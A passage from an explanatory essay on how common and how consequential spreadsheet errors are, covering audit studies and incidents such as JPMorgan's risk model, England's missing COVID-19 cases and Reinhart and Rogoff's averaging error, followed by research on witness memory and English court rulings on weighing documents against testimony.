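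Appearance affects confidence too. In a 1996 experiment by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson, which Panko describes, people judged the accuracy of spreadsheets that were short or long and well or poorly formatted. They had substantially more confidence in the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in any of the others, although by the compounding formula a longer spreadsheet should usually contain more errors. Panko suggests that people saw a file too big to check easily, took the tidy formatting as a sign of quality and stopped thinking about it. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), a study of a tool that tests spreadsheets against rules their users set, offers a similar explanation for its own participants' overconfidence. Most of them liked the look of the spreadsheet they were given to maintain.

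A well-organised spreadsheet can, however, be a sign of fewer errors. In a study by Kruck that Powell and colleagues review, an expert rated students' spreadsheets on ease of use and separation of inputs from outputs. The best-rated spreadsheets averaged four errors and the worst-rated averaged 24. A clear layout may reflect careful thinking about the calculation, and it makes the formulas easier to follow. Borders and colours are much weaker evidence of accuracy because they can be added to any file in a few minutes.

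### How far to trust the prevalence figures

Powell and colleagues are the best-known critics of the 94 percent figure. They reviewed an earlier version of Panko's tally, which covered 88 spreadsheets and also gave an average cell error rate of 5.2 percent. Three of its seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven contained little or no information on how errors were defined or looked for. The cell error rate depended mainly on 30 financial models, in which auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9 percent of the distinct formulas. These issues were queries about first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average, and nobody had established how many of the queries pointed to errors.

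The later tally of 85 spreadsheets still includes those 30 models. Without them, 50 of the remaining 55 spreadsheets (91 percent) had errors, so the headline figure barely depends on them. But 45 of the 55 came from two accounting firms, and the files their clients paid to have checked were probably not a random selection. However, both firms counted only substantial errors, and one counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if it was off by at least 5 percent.

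The share of spreadsheets found to have errors depends greatly on what counts as an error. British tax inspectors, who counted only errors large enough to require extra tax, found them in 11 percent of 273 small-business spreadsheets. Consultants Panko interviewed in 2003 estimated that about 5 percent of spreadsheets had serious errors. Powell and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support a reliable estimate, although no study that had examined spreadsheets had found errors to be rare.

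An audit meant to improve on earlier ones found errors in 47 of 50 spreadsheets. The auditors were students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training, and they followed a written procedure. They found errors in 1.8 percent of the 270,722 formulas, but more than 40 percent of the faulty cells involved hard-coding, where a number is typed directly into a formula. Under a narrower definition of error, the rate was 0.8 percent.

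*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) argues that this audit probably missed errors, noting that the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and had no help from the developers. The time seems the weaker complaint, because Panko recommends inspecting about 100 lines of program code an hour and the median spreadsheet had fewer than 200 distinct formulas. The lack of contact with the developers matters more, because the auditors accepted a suspicious formula as correct when they could not be sure it was wrong.

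For their second audit, reported in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker therefore went through every suspected error with the developer. They examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and raised 381 issues, of which only 117 turned out to be errors. This supports their objection to counting issues as errors. Nine of the spreadsheets had no confirmed errors, so 64 percent had at least one, compared with Panko's 94 percent. However, the developers were volunteers who had chosen files they understood well, so the files may have been better than most.

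Powell and colleagues then corrected each error and recorded how much the affected figure changed. For 47 of the 117 errors, it did not change. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to hold the same number as the right one. Most of the other errors whose effect they could express as a percentage changed a figure by less than 10 percent. Four changed it by more than 100 percent, and the largest error in money terms was over $100 million. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had left it because it gave the right answer.

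An error that has no effect today can still matter later. If a formula points to the wrong cell, but that cell holds the same number as the right one, the result is correct until somebody updates one of them. Before then, the developer has no sign of the mistake.

All five spreadsheets from one small consulting company were free of confirmed errors. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), a reply to the audit, argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, and that the company must have tested its files cell by cell or done something equally thorough. This is a guess, but it fits the compounding formula. Spreadsheet quality did not seem to depend on how much was at stake. One of the best files in the audit scheduled doctors and nurses, where a mistake would have been easy to spot and fix. Some of the most confusing and error-prone files calculated a financial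 firm's tax liabilities, which ran to billions of dollars.

Together, the studies support the claim that most sizeable spreadsheets contain at least one error. They do not show that most spreadsheets give seriously wrong answers, and nobody has a good estimate of how many do.

### Errors that come from editing a correct spreadsheet

Most of this research counts errors in finished files. In *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) studied how a correct formula becomes wrong when someone rearranges the cells around it. They built Kale, a prototype spreadsheet program, to prevent such errors. Twelve people, mostly students or recent graduates, did four tasks in Google Sheets, and another 13 did the same tasks in Kale.

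Suppose the school's treasurer writes a formula that averages the figures for the three food stalls, in rows 2 to 4, and the treasurer then sorts the stalls by name. The formula still averages rows 2 to 4, which may now hold the tombola, the raffle and one food stall. A formula also usually leaves out a new row added at the edge of its range, though Excel shows a warning when this happens. In a preliminary survey, none of five graduate students correctly predicted what would happen to a total when someone inserted a row directly above its range.

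| Editing operation in Google Sheets | Participants who left the resulting error in place |
|---|---|
| Inserting rows or columns next to a range | 50 to 83%, depending on the task |
| Sorting rows that a formula refers to | 56% |
| Moving cells at the edge of a range | 30% |
| Sorting rows that contain named cells | 78% |
| Copying a formula with relative references | 0% |

The percentages exclude participants who made an earlier mistake and so never encountered the problem. Some participants noticed an error but fixed only half of it. In one task, the new rows belonged at both the top and the bottom of a range, and four participants extended the formula at only one end.

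Most of these rates are about 8 to 21 times Panko's average of 3.9 percent, though Coblenz and colleagues call them orders of magnitude larger. Panko's figure is the share of cells that are wrong, whereas these are shares of people who left a particular error in a task designed to produce it. Nobody has measured how often situations like those in the tasks come up in ordinary work. Each percentage comes from only 9 to 12 people, so the exact values are also uncertain.

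Kale formulas can refer only to single cells, whole rows or whole columns, and Kale tracks those cells when they move. In five of the seven situations the tasks created, no Kale users left an error behind, although in one of those five, no Google Sheets users did either. Kale did not help when a formula averaged only part of a row and someone added a new column beside that part. In that situation, 11 of the 13 Kale users left the error in place, as did 10 of the 12 Google Sheets users.

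Even with so few participants, the experiment shows a weakness in checking a spreadsheet only once. The treasurer could have tested her food-stall average thoroughly on the day she wrote it, but sorting the list a month later would break it without her touching the formula, and the cell would still show a plausible amount.

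## Spreadsheet errors that caused serious harm

Most spreadsheet mistakes never become public. For about twenty years, the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), an association of researchers and practitioners, has collected those that did in a list of "horror stories". Thorne and Collins cleaned and classified the list. Their final set has 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026. In 71 of them, somebody wrote a wrong formula, entered a wrong value or damaged the data while moving it.

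### What the collection of incidents can show

Thorne and Collins started with 101 cases that EuSpRIG had catalogued by early 2024 and added 28 more. They then removed duplicates, cases where nobody had confirmed that a spreadsheet was involved, and a few others. They used ChatGPT to generate the first groupings, checked these case by case, and refined them into twelve categories, with each incident in only one.

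| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic | 35 | A university budget formula projected a rise in enrolment instead of a fall |
| Data entry | 19 | An accountant left out a minus sign, turning a $1.3 billion loss into a gain |
| Data handling | 17 | A power trader misaligned binding bids by cutting and pasting, at a cost of $24 million |
| Hidden or embedded data | 12 | A hospital trust published staff data stored behind a summary table |
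| Governance | 10 | A bank relied too heavily on complex trading spreadsheets |
| Capacity and format | 6 | England's COVID-19 cases exceeded a row limit |
| Deliberate manipulation | 6 | A cashier hid rows to cover up theft |
| Design | 5 | A pension fund overpaid departing members because of a hard-coded number |
| Unclassified | 5 | Reports did not explain the mistake |
| Disclosure | 3 | A school sent parents its spreadsheet of new pupils |
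| Broken links | 2 | A bad link between spreadsheets caused a $6 million error |
| Security | 1 | Attackers hid malicious software in an Excel file |

These counts add up to 121. The full list has 124 cases, but the counts seem to exclude the three marked with an asterisk. Elsewhere, Thorne and Collins give three unclassified incidents instead of five, and five cases of manipulation instead of six.

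Five of the categories (hidden data, governance, capacity and format, disclosure, and security) together contain 32 incidents. Thorne and Collins say that these incidents need not involve a wrong calculation. That description fits a leaked staff list better than England's missing COVID-19 cases, because the missing cases made the published national totals wrong. Not all the entries are separate failures. Three of the six under capacity and format concern gene names that Excel turned into dates, and one of the 35 under formula and logic seems to be a broadcast about spreadsheet disasters.

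The corpus can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use or how many failed without making the news. It over-represents severe failures, especially at public institutions, and leaves out mistakes that somebody caught in time. Trends are also uncertain. Reports of hidden data rose from four in 1995–2019 to eight in 2020–2026, but the researchers collected most of the recent cases in a separate search, and privacy law now requires organisations to report more of their data breaches.

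### JPMorgan's halved risk estimate

Value at risk (VaR) is a bank's estimate of the most that a set of investments should lose on all but its worst few days. In January 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had bet so much on corporate credit that they were over their VaR limit. The bank then approved a new model that gave a much lower VaR.

The model ran on Excel files that staff updated by copying and pasting. One step measured how much a market rate had changed relative to its level. The formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result was 10 / 105, or 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 10 / 210, or 4.8 percent. The market therefore looked less volatile than it was, which lowered the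 VaR.

Managers compared this figure with the limit, and the traders kept adding to their positions. In May 2012, after heavy losses, the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Reviewers found the division error only after that decision. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

Nobody can say how much of the loss the bank would have avoided with a correct formula, because the formula did not place the trades and the new model had other faults. According to Thorne and Collins, the bank's own inquiry also found that staff had approved the model under pressure and given it too few resources. The new model's result was about half the old model's, which should have prompted a check, but it was also the result people wanted.

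### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, commercial laboratories sent positive COVID-19 results as plain text files to Public Health England, the government agency that compiled them. *Excel* (Kelion, 2020), a BBC News report, explains that an automatic process copied the results into Excel templates. The agency's developers had chosen XLS, a file format from 1987 that holds only 65,536 rows. Each result took several rows, so a template was full at about 1,400 cases, and the process left out the rest. The newer XLSX format would have held 16 times as many rows.

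The spreadsheet templates had worked while case numbers were lower. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) says that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures. All of those patients had received their results and been advised to isolate, but contact tracers relied on the same incomplete data and so could not warn the people those patients had met. Staff discovered the problem overnight on 2 October and had sent the missing cases to the tracers by 1 a.m.

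Researchers disagree about how much harm the delay did. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared 315 local areas in England, some of which happened to have many more late cases than others. Infections later rose faster in the areas with more late cases, as would be expected if the delay spread the disease. Depending on the method, Fetzer and Graeber attributed between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths to the delay. They advised against taking these figures literally, because infections spread between areas and do not grow in a straight line.

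A later study of individual people, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from about the same days. Tracing typically took six days from the test for the delayed cases and three for the others. The researchers expected the most harm among people who had met an infected contact of the original patient. Of those who did not share a home with that contact, 7.9 percent in the delayed group caught the virus, compared with 5.9 percent in the other group. With 1,388 such people in the delayed group, the difference comes to about 28 infections. The study found no increase within households, where most recorded contacts took place, and no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

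Findlater and colleagues could count only contacts whom patients had named, and deaths were too rare for the study to detect a small effect. Area totals include people whom nobody named and infections further down the chain. But infections were already rising faster in some regions, which could have inflated the earlier estimate. That estimate also implies at least eight extra infections for every late case. The individual records make such a large effect hard to believe, although they can't rule out some extra deaths. Reports that the spreadsheet error killed 1,500 people present one study's estimate as a count.

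### Reinhart and Rogoff's omitted countries

In 2010, the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth fell sharply in countries whose public debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP. They put average growth above that level at −0.1 percent a year for advanced economies since the Second World War. Politicians in several countries cited the finding to support spending cuts.

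Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, could not reproduce the figure from public data. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he saw that an averaging formula stopped five rows too early, omitting Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a critique of this error and of two choices that were not spreadsheet errors.

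One was to leave out some early post-war years of high debt in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when growth was often strong. The other was to average each country's years first and then weight the countries equally. New Zealand's one remaining high-debt year, 1951, when it had a severe recession, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years. The table changes one thing at a time.

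| Calculation | Average yearly growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| After restoring the omitted countries | 0.3% |
| After also restoring the missing years | 1.9% |
| After also giving every year equal weight | 2.2% |

The formula error accounts for only a small part of the difference. Of the five omitted countries, only Belgium had high-debt years in the data Reinhart and Rogoff used, so correcting the range adds one country to the seven already in the average. The third row also corrects a small copying error in New Zealand's figure.

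Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong. They denied leaving out years selectively, saying that those data had not been ready when they wrote the paper, and they defended equal weighting as a way to keep a few countries with long periods of debt from dominating the result. They also pointed out that their critics' figures still showed lower growth at high debt, at 2.2 percent compared with 3.2 percent for debt between 60 and 90 percent of GDP. This supports their claim that high debt goes with lower growth, but a gap of one percentage point is much less alarming than a fall below zero. Neither calculation shows whether high debt causes slow growth or the reverse.

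The error was discovered because the authors shared the spreadsheet. Readers of the published paper could see the average but not which cells went into it. The other two choices could have been disputed even if the formula had been correct.

### A wrong date in Norway and missing votes in Putney

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests about $1.5 trillion of the country's oil money, and its managers have to stay close to a benchmark, a mix of investments based on market indexes that the finance ministry chooses. In January 2024, the fund announced it had lost about $92 million because somebody had entered the wrong date when calculating the benchmark. The head of the team responsible later said it had used 1 December instead of 1 November. The managers followed the miscalculated benchmark, so the fund held slightly the wrong mix of investments until the team noticed the error.

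The loss was about $6 for every $100,000 in the fund. An automatic check for valid dates would not have caught the mistake, because 1 December is a valid date. Someone had to compare it with the date the change was due.

In the July 2024 general election, officials in Putney, south-west London, announced totals that were missing 6,558 votes because of a spreadsheet fault. They later corrected the figures, and the winner did not change. Thorne and Collins list a similar mistake at the same election in nearby Richmond Park, where a formula error produced a wrong result for the Green Party.

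British election staff count the ballot papers in each box before sorting them by candidate. Officials in Putney should therefore have had a separate total to check against the votes they were about to announce, after allowing for spoilt papers. The paper ballots also survived, so the spreadsheet was not the only record of how people had voted.

### Sellafield's copied inspection sheets

The people in these cases wanted correct figures, unlike the workers at the Sellafield nuclear plant whose falsified inspection spreadsheets came to light in 1999. The plant made fuel pellets from a mixture of plutonium and uranium for reactors in Japan. After a machine had measured the pellets, workers were supposed to measure a sample from each lot again by hand and enter the diameters in a spreadsheet, but some copied an earlier lot's spreadsheet instead.

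Each copied spreadsheet appeared to show that somebody had done the second check. A reviewer looking for odd values would have found none, because the numbers were real measurements of other pellets. The customers relied on these records, and some of the fuel had already gone to Japan.

Honest measurements of two lots would almost never match so closely. If each of 20 pellet readings can take five equally likely values, the chance that a second lot gives the same readings in the same order is 1 in 5^20, or about 1 in 95 trillion. Real pellet sizes cluster around a target, so matches are more likely than that, but a long run of identical readings is still evidence of copying.

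The company suspended production at the facility, took back the fuel and paid about £40 million in compensation. Britain's nuclear inspectorate judged the fuel safe to use because of the machine measurements and other checks, but Thorne and Collins describe its mass and quality as unknown. They report that an inquiry put less blame on the workers than on the managers who had kept safety records in an unprotected spreadsheet.

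Reconciliation, which catches many honest errors, can fail if the person responsible for a false figure also controls the check. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, hid $691 million of losses over four years, partly by manipulating spreadsheet data. He persuaded a supervisor that nobody needed to reconcile his paperwork, and the fraud came out when someone noticed that the reconciliations had stopped. Thorne and Collins recommend that organisations have someone else check the figures against outside records.

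### The Afghan applicants in the hidden rows

In February 2022, an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence e-mailed a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to the United Kingdom, many because they had worked with British forces. The official thought it held about 150 entries, but hidden rows contained the details of roughly 18,700 applicants, some of whom the Taliban might want to punish. Hiding a row in Excel leaves its contents in the file, and anyone who receives the file can display them again with a couple of clicks.

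The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. A court then banned reporting of the leak and of the ban itself for nearly two years. Meanwhile, the government secretly resettled people it thought were in danger. Estimates of the cost range from hundreds of millions of pounds to billions. A review for the government in 2025 concluded that appearing on the list was unlikely on its own to make someone a target, so it is disputed how much the leak added to the physical danger.

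A record's accuracy and persistence are valuable only when the right people hold it. This leak could do harm without any error in the file's data. Accurate names and contact details were more dangerous to the applicants than wrong ones would have been, and because the file persisted, the ministry could not recall the copies.

In 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland made a similar mistake when it answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that included a tab listing the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and civilian staff. That November, the UK's data protection regulator warned public bodies not to release original spreadsheets, but several councils and hospitals later did so anyway.

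Thorne and Collins suggest exporting the data to a PDF or to CSV, a plain text format, before sharing it. A CSV file leaves out other worksheets and the data stored behind summary tables, but Excel normally includes hidden rows. Anyone who opens the new file can see those rows, so the sender has to check it for them before sending it.

### Whether authority matters more than the size of the error

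Thorne and Collins conclude that the size of an error rarely decides whether it becomes a disaster. They give more weight to the spreadsheet's criticality, meaning the importance of the decisions it makes or supports. For example, they compare Conviviality, a British drinks company, with Snyder County, Pennsylvania. Conviviality collapsed in 2018 after a £5.2 million spreadsheet error contributed to profit warnings. In Snyder County, a similar kind of error in 2015 led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

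These two cases don't separate the effect of a spreadsheet's authority from the effect of the error's size. The first error was many times larger, the company was already fragile, and the county was lucky that the correction went in its favour. Other cases in the corpus separate the two better. In 1995, a missing minus sign changed a fund's estimated dividend by $2.6 billion, but the main result was a letter telling shareholders not to expect the money. In 2023, a badly built scoring sheet involved no money, but because recruiters used it to decide who could have a job, every trainee anaesthetist in Wales was declared "unappointable".

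However, the corpus can't test the conclusion properly. Incidents mostly entered it because they had serious consequences, which errors in minor spreadsheets seldom have. A fair test would also need many errors that did little damage despite being in important spreadsheets, and most of those never reach the news. The reasoning may also be circular if people call a spreadsheet critical only after it has caused a disaster.

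The size of an error also matters when a decision depends on a threshold. The 6,558 missing votes in Putney did not change the winner, but the same error in a seat decided by 50 votes could have put the wrong person in Parliament. At JPMorgan, a 2 percent error in the risk estimate would probably have made little difference, whereas the actual error halved the figures for market movements and helped to bring the estimate under its limit.

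How quickly somebody can find and reverse an error may matter as much as either. In 2026, a shifted row in a state spreadsheet caused California to send Sutter County about $80 million too much for education. The county noticed the error and returned the money. When the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com sent a customer A$10.5 million because someone had typed an account number in the payment field, nobody noticed for seven months. The Afghan applicants' details could not be taken back.

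The people who rely on a spreadsheet's result may never open the file. Politicians quoted Reinhart and Rogoff's average from a published paper, and the contact tracers worked from a list in another system. To find its important spreadsheets, an organisation therefore has to trace where their figures go, including figures that staff copy into reports or software passes on automatically.

The evidence for a general law linking authority to harm is therefore weak. The advice Thorne and Collins draw from that law, to take the most care in checking the spreadsheets that decide the most, is still sound because people can tell how much a spreadsheet decides without knowing the size of any undiscovered error in it. Election officials, for example, know before the count that their spreadsheet will supply the result they announce.

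## How reliable human testimony is, and when documents are preferred to it

At the Hobart racecourse, the people who trusted their memories were right and the spreadsheet was wrong. But courts often hear honest witnesses who are sure of something that did not happen. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for more than a century, and since 2013 English judges have disagreed about how much this research should lead them to prefer documents over testimony.

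### How honest witnesses come to be wrong

Some witnesses lie, though perhaps not many. In *Judging Truth from Memory*, a November 2023 lecture to commercial barristers, the English Court of Appeal judge Popplewell estimated from experience that only a small number do so in commercial cases. He thought most false evidence comes from people who believe it. But judges cannot count the lies they miss, and people are bad at spotting lies. When the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about two hundred experiments in 2006, they found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

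Honest witnesses can make mistakes when they perceive an event, not only when they remember it. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a film of students passing basketballs and asked them to count the passes between players in white shirts. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game and stop to beat their chest. People also take in more of what they already understand. In a study Popplewell describes, chess masters who looked at a board for five seconds could place 16 pieces correctly on average, while novices could place four. When the positions made no sense in a game, the masters did no better than the novices. Expectations matter too, so someone who goes into a business meeting hoping for agreement may hear a vague reply as a yes.

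People forget quickly at first and more slowly later. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he retained 44 percent of a list of nonsense syllables after an hour, 33 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. Those percentages don't apply to meetings or car crashes, but most later studies have found the same pattern. Researchers who repeatedly questioned people about the attacks of 11 September 2001 found rapid forgetting in the first year and little more over the next nine years. A note written on the evening of a meeting can therefore preserve a lot that its writer would soon have forgotten, while a witness at a trial may remember about as much after eight years as after three.

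People recall an event by rebuilding it from what they have retained and filling the gaps with what usually happens, or with what they think they would have done. Later they may remember the rebuilt version. Popplewell had been telling the story of one of his early cases, about a ship that ran aground, for some forty years. When he checked the law report for his lecture, he found that some of his details were wrong.

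Other people can also fill gaps in a witness's memory. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "smashed into" in place of "hit", and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass, although the film contained none.

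| Question about speed | Students who reported broken glass |
|---|---|
| "Smashed into" | 32% |
| "Hit" | 14% |
| None | 12% |

Changing one verb more than doubled the rate of false reports, though two thirds of the students in the "smashed" group still answered correctly. The experiment can't show how many of the others falsely remembered glass and how many had no memory either way and guessed from the verb. The difference hardly matters to a court, because in both cases the answer is wrong and the witness is not lying.

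Preparing for a trial exposes a witness to many such influences. Lawyers question the witness, draft a statement, send it back for changes and show the witness old e-mails to "refresh" a memory. Popplewell points out that an e-mail can revive a real memory or create one that is only as accurate as the e-mail, and the witness can't tell which has happened. If five employees have read the same inaccurate note, all five may honestly repeat its error. He therefore warns judges against relying on the number of witnesses who agree, for the same reason that copies of a figure add nothing to the evidence for it.

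### When an eyewitness's confidence is good evidence

In 1985, an American jury convicted Ronald Cotton of rape, largely because the victim, Jennifer Thompson, confidently identified him in court. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) retells the case because Thompson had been much less certain long before the trial. When police first showed her a set of photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police told her she had done well, and she became more and more certain.

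By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 American convictions, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70 percent of them. Several state courts responded by telling jurors to give little or no weight to a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells argue that those courts failed to distinguish confidence at the first identification from confidence at trial. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a study of 161 cases in which a witness had confidently misidentified the defendant in court. In the 92 cases with information on how sure the witness had been at first, none had been confident. The witness's initial confidence is unknown in the other 69, so the study does not rule out first identifications that were both confident and wrong.

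Wixted and Wells call the conditions for a fair first test "pristine". Police show the witness one suspect among at least five "fillers", similar-looking people they know to be innocent. The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect and warns the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness immediately says how confident they are, before anyone comments on the choice.

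Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, analysed an experiment of this kind with 6,230 participants, who each saw a mock crime from one of five simulated distances. The table covers the lineups that showed all the faces at once, about half of which included the culprit. The rest had no designated innocent suspect, so the researchers counted a sixth of the wrong choices in those lineups as identifications of an innocent suspect. The last column is calculated from their counts.

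| Confidence, out of 100 | Culprit identified | Innocent suspect identified (estimate) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 262 | 65 | 80% |
| 70 to 80 | 219 | 20 | 92% |
| 90 to 100 | 414 | 9 | 98% |

The most confident witnesses were about 97 percent correct when the results included lineups that showed the faces one at a time. Accuracy is harder to measure in real cases because nobody knows for certain who is guilty. For 348 lineups in Houston, mostly with witnesses to armed robberies, the researchers used a statistical model and estimated that confident witnesses were also about 97 percent accurate. That figure assumes that half of the suspects were guilty, but the researchers estimated with the same model that 35 percent were. Using that share in Bayes' theorem lowers the accuracy of a confident identification to about 95 percent, so roughly one in twenty would point to an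 innocent person.

A poor view of the crime mostly makes witnesses less confident. In one experiment, 33 percent of participants who saw the culprit from 10 feet identified a suspect with high confidence, compared with less than 3 percent at 210 feet. Of the few highly confident identifications at 210 feet, 89 percent were still correct. In another experiment, only 63 percent of confident identifications at about 66 feet were correct, but that figure comes from just 19 identifications. Wixted and Mickes accept that it is an open question whether confident witnesses are reliable in extremely bad conditions.

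So courts have lately put too little trust in an eyewitness's first statement and too much in the same person's certainty in the witness box. All of these figures concern recognising a stranger's face in a lineup, so they don't measure how well confidence predicts accuracy when someone recalls the words used at a meeting. Many commercial trials depend on that kind of recall.

### The English debate over documents and recollection

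The best-known judicial statement comes from *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, an investment dispute that Mr Justice Leggatt decided in the High Court in 2013. He thought that the legal system had not absorbed the psychology of memory, and that people wrongly take a vivid memory or a confident witness as a sign of accuracy. In commercial cases, he wrote, a judge should "place little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and should work from the documents and from known or probable facts. Leggatt still saw a use for witnesses, mainly because lawyers can question them about the documents and their own working practices.

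Other judges cited the passage, and it began to look like a rule. In *Kogan v Martin*, a dispute over who had written the screenplay of the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*, the trial judge cited it in rejecting the account of the opera singer Julia Kogan. He called much of her evidence "vague and rambling", according to *Witness statements and the fallibility of memory*, a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. She and the screenwriter, Nicholas Martin, had been a couple, and couples don't usually keep records of their conversations. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that *Gestmin* lays down no general principle and that judges must make findings on all the evidence, even though memory is fallible, according to Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence*. At the second trial, Kogan won recognition as a joint author with a 20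 percent share.

Another judge made a sharper complaint the same year, in a High Court medical negligence case. 1 Crown Office Row's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019) quotes his objection that the *Gestmin* passage seemed more authoritative each time another judge relied on it, an approach he found "fraught with danger". If the later judges had simply adopted Leggatt's view, their agreement did not independently support it.

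In his lecture, Popplewell goes further and questions the preference for documents itself. He argues that parties usually settle when the documents are clear, so the disputes that reach trial are disproportionately ones where the documents are ambiguous or don't address the issue. A document made soon after an event also depends on how its author perceived and interpreted the event, so if the author misheard something, the document will contain the error.

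He is also wary of a judge's sense of what probably happened. In his story, a judge found after a 44-day trial that a ship had run aground by accident, although it sounded like insurance fraud. The ship ran gently onto sand on a calm, clear night, right in front of a lighthouse, with an unqualified officer whom the owners had just flown out. But the three men on the bridge had no common language, and the officer had not understood the lookout's warnings.

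He argues less convincingly that for every honest but mistaken recollection a court rejects, it accepts at least one accurate one. When two witnesses contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one of them has to be right even if both are guessing, so this doesn't measure how good memory is in general.

The two judges disagree less than their reputations suggest. Leggatt was writing about commercial cases, which usually involve thousands of e-mails, and Popplewell calls documents a very valuable tool. They differ most over what to do when an apparently clear document conflicts with an honest witness.

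### *Jaffe v Greybull Capital*: testing a note of a meeting

Cockerill (2024) had to decide this question in *Jaffe v Greybull Capital LLP*. Monarch, a British airline, sold tickets months ahead, and the German bank Wirecard handled many of the card payments. If Monarch failed, Wirecard would have to refund passengers who had not yet flown. In October 2016, Monarch announced a £165 million investment from its owner, the investment firm Greybull. Under a confidential arrangement, most of the money came from the aircraft maker Boeing, which passed it through a Greybull company in return for an order of 30 jets.

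On 17 October, executives from Monarch and Wirecard met in Munich with Marc Meyohas, a partner in Greybull. Wirecard later agreed to carry more of the risk of refunds. Monarch collapsed a year later, and the Wirecard side sued, alleging that Meyohas had lied at the meeting about where the money came from. The dispute was over whether he had made the alleged statements. Everyone agreed that they would have been false and that he would have known it, and he called one of them "a grotesque lie".

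Wirecard's main evidence was a note by one of its managers, Martin Hilz. He took handwritten notes at the meeting, spoke to one colleague, and e-mailed a page and a half to the others the next day. He wrote that Boeing "did not contribute capital to Monarch" or provide any to Greybull "in any way", and that the money came entirely from the assets of Greybull's owners. Colleagues who had been there praised the note and corrected none of this. The other side accepted that the rest of the note was accurate apart from trivial slips, and nobody doubted that Hilz was honest and careful. Under the usual reading of *Gestmin*, the court should have readily accepted the note.

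Cockerill saw that this argument left out the possibility that Hilz had misunderstood the meeting and faithfully written down his misunderstanding. She therefore checked the note against what else she knew.

Three days before the meeting, Monarch's team had circulated a script for such occasions. According to the script, Boeing had "not provided equity or loans to Monarch". This was literally true, since the money had gone through Greybull's company, but easy to misunderstand. Because the team had prepared for questions about Boeing, Meyohas was unlikely to have said something false out of surprise.

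He also had little to gain from lying. Cockerill thought him capable of lying in business if he felt he needed to. But Wirecard had not put the source of the money on the agenda or told Monarch that it mattered, and its own e-mails before the meeting were mostly about loans, collateral and ticket sales. Two Monarch executives at the meeting knew the truth. They would probably not have contradicted him openly in front of Wirecard's executives, but Cockerill believed that one of them would have found a way to correct a lie, quietly during the meeting or afterwards.

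She concluded that Meyohas had kept close to the script on Boeing and had also said something about families, perhaps "a pool of family investors", which would have been accurate. Hilz had been working in his second language from incomplete notes, and had turned this into a slightly different statement that was false. The note was "entirely innocently" inaccurate on the one point that mattered, and the claim failed.

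The judgment does not show that memory is more reliable than documents. The witnesses on both sides conceded that their unaided memories were missing or unreliable, and the strongest evidence against the note was another document, the script. The burden of proof also mattered, because Wirecard's side had to show that the lie was more likely than not, and courts expect strong evidence of fraud. Much of the remaining argument relied on how a businessman would probably behave, a kind of reasoning that Popplewell had warned about a year earlier in the lecture that Cockerill quotes at length. Another judge could reasonably have given Hilz's note more weight.

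Even this judgment contains a copying error. It first quotes the script as referring to an investment of £118 million, but later, when comparing the script with the note, it quotes the figure as £18 million.

### What questioning adds

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (275d), Socrates compares writing to painting. He says painted figures look alive but don't answer questions, and a reader who wants to know more about a text gets only the same words again. If the head teacher wants to know whether the £431 beside the cake stall in the school's spreadsheet includes the £25 of change, rereading the cell won't help, but she can ask the volunteer and may have an answer in a few seconds.

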